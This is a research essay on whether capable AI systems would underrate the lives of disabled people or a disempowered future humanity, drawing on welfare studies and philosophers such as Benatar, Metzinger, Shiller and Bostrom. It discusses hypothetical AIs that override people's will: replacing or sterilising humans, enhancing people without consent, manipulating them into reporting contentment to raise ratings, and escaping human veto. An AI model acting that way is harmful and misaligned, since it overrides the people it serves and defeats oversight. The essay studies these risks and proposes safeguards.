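Dash and colleagues describe a study in which models rated 100 ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did. Standard tests could make such differences harder to notice. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Common Sense or Ableism?* that what counts as common sense in tests of models may not apply to disabled people. If a test's only correct answer for how someone gets to the second floor were "the stairs", a model that answered "the lift" would lose marks.

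An AI system could also adopt the public's view of illness more directly, by looking up official health weights when it compares treatments for a health service. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* is based on interviews with 1,200 members of the British public, who each valued ten health states by time trade-off. The worst state got a weight of −0.567, meaning that the public considered it worse than being dead. A system that used these weights would apply the public's view of severe illness even if its training had not biased it.

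Telling a model about a known error may reduce that error, but it can also change the model's other estimates. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku overestimated life satisfaction in four African countries, so they told it that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied than people elsewhere. Its estimates for those countries became more accurate, though still too high, and its estimates for Latin America also changed. An instruction to rate disabled people's lives higher might also raise a model's estimates for people in chronic pain, whose lives outsiders already tend to overrate.

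## Arguments on whether a far more capable AI would underrate a diminished humanity

The AI in this section is far more capable than any that researchers have tested, and the people it judges don't exist yet. Whether it would repeat the outsiders' error is therefore a matter of inference, mostly from studies in which humans judged other humans. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Humanity loses much of its ability, influence or independence compared with its past or with AI. Such a humanity is called diminished here.
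2. An AI judges these people's lives without living such a life itself.
3. Outsiders underrate diminished lives.
4. The AI acts on its estimate.

If all four are true, the AI could harm people because it wrongly believed their lives were poor. No published work appears to make the whole argument. The closest discussions are by philosophers who ask whether a superior observer would be right to think little of human life.

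### What humanity would have lost

The first premise is a hypothesis about the future, and it leaves open how well people would live. People without power might have excellent medicine and plenty of time for their friends, or they might be hungry. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the possibility that AI systems permanently disempower humanity. It grants that someone could question whether this would be an existential catastrophe, since the loss would matter less if the AI systems went on to create a good future.

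Studies of disability can't show which is more likely. A woman with paraplegia can still vote, own a house and sue her employer. None of the studies followed a whole population that had lost control of its future, so applying their results to one is a large extrapolation.

Some of the harm disabled people suffer might disappear if everyone had the same limits, because nobody would design buildings or jobs for a more able majority. But disabled people can now turn to other humans for help, whereas a diminished humanity might have only the AI. Later generations would have no memory of what their ancestors could do. If they resembled the adults with spina bifida or cerebral palsy who were about as satisfied as other adults, an observer who imagined them grieving for lost abilities would be especially wrong.

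### Whether the AI would be an outsider

The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, imagined a similar observer in 2006. *ベネターの反出生主義における障害平等論の検討* (Nozaki, 2022), a Japanese paper on Benatar and disability, sets out the passage. Benatar accepts that non-disabled people underrate disabled lives, but adds that they overlook their own limits, such as being unable to fly, because everyone shares them. He argues that an extraterrestrial free of all suffering would judge any human life worse than never existing.

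Benatar thinks the extraterrestrial would be right. But if non-disabled people misjudge disabled lives partly because they haven't lived them, the extraterrestrial might misjudge all human lives for the same reason. Benatar therefore needs an independent reason to think that everyone overrates their own life, and he offers one, discussed below.

Nozaki objects that the extraterrestrial, unlike a non-disabled person, has no limits or pain and doesn't live alongside us. People build railways and divide up work because they can't do everything alone, and they find joy in working out together how to ease someone's pain. An observer who needed nobody might count this dependence as a defect. Nozaki admits that disabled people being glad they were born doesn't refute Benatar.

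An AI would probably be less remote from people than the extraterrestrial, because it would share their planet, talk to them, and perhaps rely on them for electricity and repairs. Contact seems to help human outsiders a little, since students who knew a paraplegic estimated that paraplegics were in better moods than other students did. But it doesn't make outsiders accurate, as carers who live with people who have dementia still predict their answers badly. An AI could know more about human lives than any carer and still be an outsider, because it would not have lived one.

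### Which human errors would carry over

Whether an AI would also underrate these lives depends on why humans do. The table gives a judgment, inferred from the human studies, on whether each cause would apply to an AI.

| Cause of the human error | Would an AI share it? | Could better data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to what is lost | Possibly, if it learned from outsiders' writing | Largely |
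| Failure to foresee adaptation | Possibly, for the same reason | Largely |
| One's own abilities as the standard | Possibly, in a different form | Only in part |
| Distrust of contented reports | Possibly, and perhaps more strongly | Not without other evidence about the reports |

Human outsiders rarely find out how wrong they were. An emergency doctor who expects a patient to be miserable doesn't usually meet that patient five years later. An AI could forecast the moods of millions of people, check each forecast a year later, and correct itself. It could also use records of people's whole weeks, so it would not have to imagine the parts of life that a disability doesn't affect. This should remove much of the error from the focusing illusion and projection bias, but only if the AI treats people's own reports of their moods as correct.

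Judging others by one's own abilities is harder to correct because it can be a value judgment. Brooke Alan Trisel, a critic of Benatar, said that we should judge human lives by what the laws of nature allow. Benatar (2012) replied that we can judge them against perfection, much as a teacher marks essays out of 100. An AI that used this standard might know exactly how everyone felt and still rate human life very low.

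Benatar's analogy shows that a scale can have a top that nobody reaches, but not where the pass mark should be. Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, asks why future beings who live for thousands of years without disease shouldn't be our standard. But he also points out that we could compare ourselves with people in the past, or with imaginary creatures who are far worse off. An AI that compared humans only with itself would learn that they lacked some of its abilities, but they could still have good lives.

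In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that a "posthuman" life, with far greater health, intelligence or emotional capacity than any human now has, could be much better than ours. But he also says that paraplegic people are typically better judges than outsiders of whether their lives are worth continuing, and that a 90-year-old is better placed than a 20-year-old to judge life at 90. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, in which 40.8% would not accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. The patients were willing to give up significantly less time than their surrogates assumed.

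Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue for enhancement. People with high abilities seem especially keen to improve them further, and he thinks they are generally better judges of what such abilities are worth. An AI might claim to be a better judge than us on the same grounds, but unlike a person who has gained an ability, an AI that was never human has not lived both with and without its abilities. It might be a good judge of their value and still know little about life without them.

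### Why an AI might distrust contented people

Benatar gives three reasons to doubt people's ratings of their own lives. Most people are biased towards optimism. They adapt, so their ratings recover even when their circumstances don't improve. They also compare themselves with others, so they tend to overlook any harm that everyone suffers.

The last reason would matter a lot for a diminished humanity. If everybody had lost the same abilities, nobody would look worse off than their neighbours, and an AI might conclude that people were content only because they had nobody better off to compare themselves with. Even if it were right about the cause, it could be wrong to infer that they were badly off. Not envying anyone may also spare people some real unhappiness.

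The evidence on adaptation is weaker than Benatar suggests. In the German panel, people with severe and lasting disabilities kept rating their lives well below their original level, so ratings do respond to circumstances. Benatar has an answer to this too. When the philosopher Saul Smilansky pointed out that people report more happiness in the societies where we would expect it, Benatar replied that those differences could be real even if people everywhere overrate their lives.

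People might call their lives good even if they were bad, and comparing groups of people can't rule this out. But Marsh shows that this possibility isn't evidence that life is bad. Similarly, people living in a computer simulation would believe that they weren't in one, but it doesn't follow that we are in one. Marsh adds that people also adapt to good things and overlook many of them. He thinks many lives may be too hard to assess, or too mixed for either optimism or pessimism to fit. An AI that accepted this reasoning would have grounds to be uncertain about how good human lives are, but not to be confident that they are bad.

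### How distrust changes an estimate

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Before asking anyone, an AI predicts that well-being in a diminished humanity averages 3 out of 10. Its uncertainty has a variance of 1, which means a standard deviation of one point. People then report an average of 7. If the possible errors follow bell curves centred on zero, the AI's best estimate is a weighted average:

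estimate = (1 − w) × 3 + w × 7

w = variance of the prediction ÷ (variance of the prediction + variance of the reports)

Suppose the AI suspects that all the reports share a bias of unknown size, with a variance of 4. Then w = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.8. If it trusts the reports and gives them a variance of 0.25, w = 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, and the estimate is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.2. Two AIs with the same data could therefore disagree by 2.4 points because they made different assumptions about human honesty or self-knowledge.

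The disagreement doesn't disappear as more people answer. Suppose each person's report also contains an individual error with a variance of 9, perhaps because of a bad night's sleep. These errors cancel out in a large group, but the suspected bias doesn't, because everyone shares it. With *n* reports, the variance of their average is the variance of the shared bias plus 9 ÷ *n*.

| Number of reports, averaging 7 | Estimate if the AI suspects a large shared bias (variance 4) | Estimate if it suspects a small one (variance 0.25) |
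|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The distrustful AI would need evidence about the bias itself, because a million more people saying they were happy would not change its estimate. It could sample people's moods as they occurred, or check whether they also rated unrelated misfortunes generously, as researchers did with diabetes and emphysema patients. If these checks found no sign of inflation, the suspected variance should shrink and the estimate should rise. These checks can't exclude an illusion that affects every measure equally, so an AI that insisted on excluding one would never change its mind.

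The AI should also doubt its own prediction. Healthy people's forecasts of mood on dialysis were too low by 1.08 points on a four-point range, or 2.7 points on a ten-point range. If the AI treated 2.7 as the standard deviation of an outsider's error, its prediction would have a variance of about 7. Even with the large suspected bias, w would be 7 ÷ 11, or about 0.64, and the estimate would be about 5.5. An AI with much better data than those forecasters could justify more confidence, but only after showing that its forecasts for similar people had been accurate.

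### A benevolent AI that wants no more humans

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that completely distrusts contentment. It knows more than humanity does, reasons better about ethics, and respects the values that people gave it. It learns from its data that conscious creatures suffer, and have their wishes frustrated, far more often than they could ever discover for themselves. They can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a drive to go on living no matter what. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, the AI concludes that it would be best if no more such beings came into existence.

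The philosopher Metzinger says this is a thought experiment, not a prediction. He also says the premise about hidden suffering might be false, or that people might make it false through meditation, drugs or brain technology. Anti-natalists, who think it is bad to bring people into existence, generally don't want to kill anyone who already exists.

The story stipulates that the AI is right about suffering. But an AI that had made the outsiders' error could behave the same way, dismissing happy people as deluded and explaining their objections as part of the delusion. To tell which AI they faced, people would have to ask what evidence could change its mind. An AI that counted every good report as a symptom of existence bias would be reasoning in a circle, as Ubel's colleague did.

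Even with accurate facts about suffering, the AI could reach its conclusion only if it also held that preventing suffering matters more than happiness or people's wish to go on living. Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that the outcome depends on how the AI's creators taught it ethics. If they taught it to infer people's values from their choices, it could never conclude that those choices were biased. If they taught it to work out what better-informed people would want, the result would depend on which of many methods it used.

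Gloor therefore asks whether we should let an AI overrule our wish to exist or veto that in advance. Past generations had moral blind spots, and he thinks a veto could preserve ours. Without a veto, though, an AI might call something moral progress that had nothing to do with what we meant by ethics.

### Contentment that the AI produced

An AI could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it manages people's homes, news, medicine and friendships, and they tell it they are happy. If it takes their answers at face value, it may overrate lives that it has impoverished.

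People who depended on an AI for food might say they were satisfied only because they were afraid to complain. The AI might also lower their expectations. If it never mentioned that their ancestors had governed themselves, they might not miss self-government. It could also change their feelings directly. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) mentions the risk that an AI might decide it was best for humanity to put everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. It also quotes Bostrom's idea of a "false utopia", which people might judge desirable although they had irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

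If people are only pretending to be happy, a defender of any theory of well-being can count their good reports as false. The theories disagree if a drug makes people feel wonderful for the rest of their lives. A hedonist would have to say that their lives contain a great deal of well-being, whatever its cause. An objective-list theorist could say that they have lost knowledge, achievement or real friendship, and a desire theorist would ask whether they would still want the drug if they understood it. An AI could therefore overrate these lives by mistaking the facts or by using a theory of well-being that leaves something out.

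Suppose that in the earlier example people's lives are really worth 4, but the AI's influence has raised their reports to 9. An AI that predicted 3 and trusted the reports would estimate 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8, almost four points too high. The distrustful AI would estimate 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2, which is nearly right. Its distrust misled it about people who were content for good reasons but would help it here, so no fixed level of trust is right for both cases.

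The AI may also have an incentive to produce contentment, particularly if its developers reward it for high ratings. Disturbingly, it could do so by taking away hope, which seemed to keep some of the colostomy patients in *Happily Hopeless* from adapting. An AI that optimized only for satisfaction might make people's loss of control permanent. Even if they later became sincerely content, that would not show that the AI had been right to take the choice away.

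Researchers could test for this kind of contentment in several ways. They could compare people under the AI's influence with others who live mostly without it, or record what people want before the AI changes their circumstances. They could also tell people how their contentment came about and ask whether they still endorse it, which is close to Begon's test for adaptive preferences. All of these checks would need investigators whom the AI hadn't influenced, and such people might be hard to find.

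### What an AI might do with a low estimate

A low estimate need not lead to harm, since a kind AI that thought people were doing badly might send more doctors. But it changes which kinds of help look worthwhile, as it does with health weights. Suppose the AI can either keep one person alive for ten more years at their current well-being, or alter someone who would live for ten years anyway so that their well-being rises to 9. If the AI estimates current well-being at 3.8, the extra years count for 38 points and the alteration for 52. If it estimates 6.2, the extra years count for 62 and the alteration for 28. The AI would therefore choose the alteration over keeping someone alive only if it held the lower estimate.

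The AI might also withdraw resources from people altogether. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, asks whether some future beings' lives could deserve priority over ours, as a human life does over a frog's. A classical utilitarian, who cares about total pleasure and pain, might say so of a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) notes that some researchers want developers to take the possible well-being of AI systems seriously, and studies how this might conflict with safety. An AI that underrated human lives would favour its own kind more in such conflicts, though it could also favour its own kind without underrating us.

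Another danger is that a well-meaning AI would enhance people who don't want to be enhanced. It might see a contented person with an ordinary memory as a patient in need of treatment. Bostrom's case for enhancement doesn't support treating people against their will. He thinks people would most clearly remain themselves if they freely and competently chose each step, and if the changes were gradual and left their old abilities and relationships intact. He also describes a Mr Bloggs, whose wife strongly wants him not to become posthuman. Because his commitment to her matters so much to him, the change might be bad for him even if it made him healthier and cleverer. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) likewise says transhumanists want individuals to have broad discretion over which technologies they apply to themselves.

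Letting people choose may not be enough if prejudice against limited bodies influences their choices. In *Vile Sovereigns in Bioethical Debate*, Hall (2013) criticises transhumanism from the standpoint of disability studies and calls on disability scholars to challenge it. If an AI described every unenhanced life as a misfortune, people might come to believe it and accept enhancement for that reason, much as someone newly paralysed may believe what others say about paralysis.

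The most extreme response would be to replace humanity. Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are. He assumes we will be able to build conscious artificial beings without our illnesses and cruelty. They might live much better lives and use fewer resources, so he concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the world to them.

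Under Shiller's proposal, humans would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have artificial company. He doesn't propose killing anyone or forcing the change on people who oppose it. He leaves open whether people have a duty to make this change, and accepts that some readers will take the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

Correcting an underestimate of human well-being would weaken Shiller's argument but not defeat it. If human lives averaged 7 for well-being and artificial ones 9, he could still prefer the artificial ones. A better reply is that well-being isn't the only thing that matters. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them. They would consider a successor only if some other threat pushed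 humanity to the brink of extinction. Because their reply doesn't depend on how happy people are, it would still apply if an AI underestimated human well-being. But if the artificial beings were also sentient, conscious and rational, the same reasoning would seem to give them intrinsic value too, and it would not settle how to divide scarce resources between them and humans.

Shiller considers two objections that resemble arguments about disability. The first is that imperfection can make life deeper. He answers that people could design artificial beings with whatever imperfections were good for them. The second is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could be more diverse, and that a token number of humans would be enough. This second answer ignores what people themselves would lose. Someone who wants to raise children in a living human culture would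 lose something if only a token community survived, even if an outsider judged the world equally diverse.

How bad the end of humanity would be also depends on how it came about. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) finds nearly universal agreement that extinction would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Even most philosophers who think a world without humans would be better accept this. Philosophers disagree about a painless extinction that everyone chose. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing about it would be bad, while further-loss views also count the loss of what would have happened afterwards. It would therefore be wrong on almost every view for an AI to kill or sterilise people because it thought their lives were poor, even if its estimate were correct.

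### Safeguards against acting on the error

As a safeguard, developers could give people's own reports a minimum weight. With a minimum of 0.5 in the worked example, the AI's estimate could not fall below 5. The philosopher David Velleman, whom Marsh quotes, similarly thinks we should generally defer to people about whether their lives are worth living, although they aren't infallible. *Cripping AI* (2026) argues that AI research should centre disabled people's lived experience and take gaze and gesture seriously as communication. An AI that followed this advice would include people who can't fill in a questionnaire.

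However, a minimum weight makes the overrating problem worse. If the AI had raised people's reports to 9, a weight of 0.5 would give an estimate of 6 for lives worth 4. Developers would have to suspend the rule whenever the AI had influenced the answers, and somebody else would have to decide when it had.

Developers might instead try to protect people by teaching the AI to overestimate how good human lives are. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that false beliefs are a dangerous safeguard. An AI taught that humans are more valuable than any group of happier beings might look for a reason why, decide that it was human DNA, and replace people with unconscious creatures that had it. The paper recommends fixed prohibitions, which would forbid an AI to harm us even if it believed that other beings' lives were more valuable than ours. Prohibitions protect people even when the AI's estimate of their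 lives is wrong, but only against the acts they cover, so a rule against killing would not stop the AI from giving people's farmland to data centres.

Consent protects people in a similar way, because an AI that must ask before changing someone doesn't need to know how good their life is. It works best for enhancement, which people can refuse individually, and less well for shared resources. Future generations can't consent at all. An AI skilled at persuasion could also get agreement from people who would have refused if left alone to think. At a minimum, people would need independent advice, time, and a way to refuse without losing the AI's help.

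Human oversight adds a check on the AI's judgment, but the overseers may share its mistake. If they were like the emergency staff in Gerhart's survey, they might approve a plan to let severely injured people die because they would not want to live with such injuries themselves. The overseers should therefore include people who live with the conditions being judged. In this scenario, humanity may also have already lost the ability to stop the AI, which oversight requires, so any veto would have to be in place and secure before that happened.

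The strongest case is for avoiding irreversible acts. If an AI wrongly leaves people as they are for a year, it can offer them help the next year, but if it wrongly replaces them, nobody will be left to correct it. Similarly, Gloor thinks utopias may be fragile, and he wants plans with safeguards so that a small mistake doesn't produce something much worse than if nobody had tried to build one.

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. Outsiders tend to underrate how bad life with pain is, so an AI that did nothing until it was certain could leave people in agony, and some would die before it acted. The AI could instead offer them pain relief that they were free to refuse or stop, and ask them afterwards whether the relief had helped.
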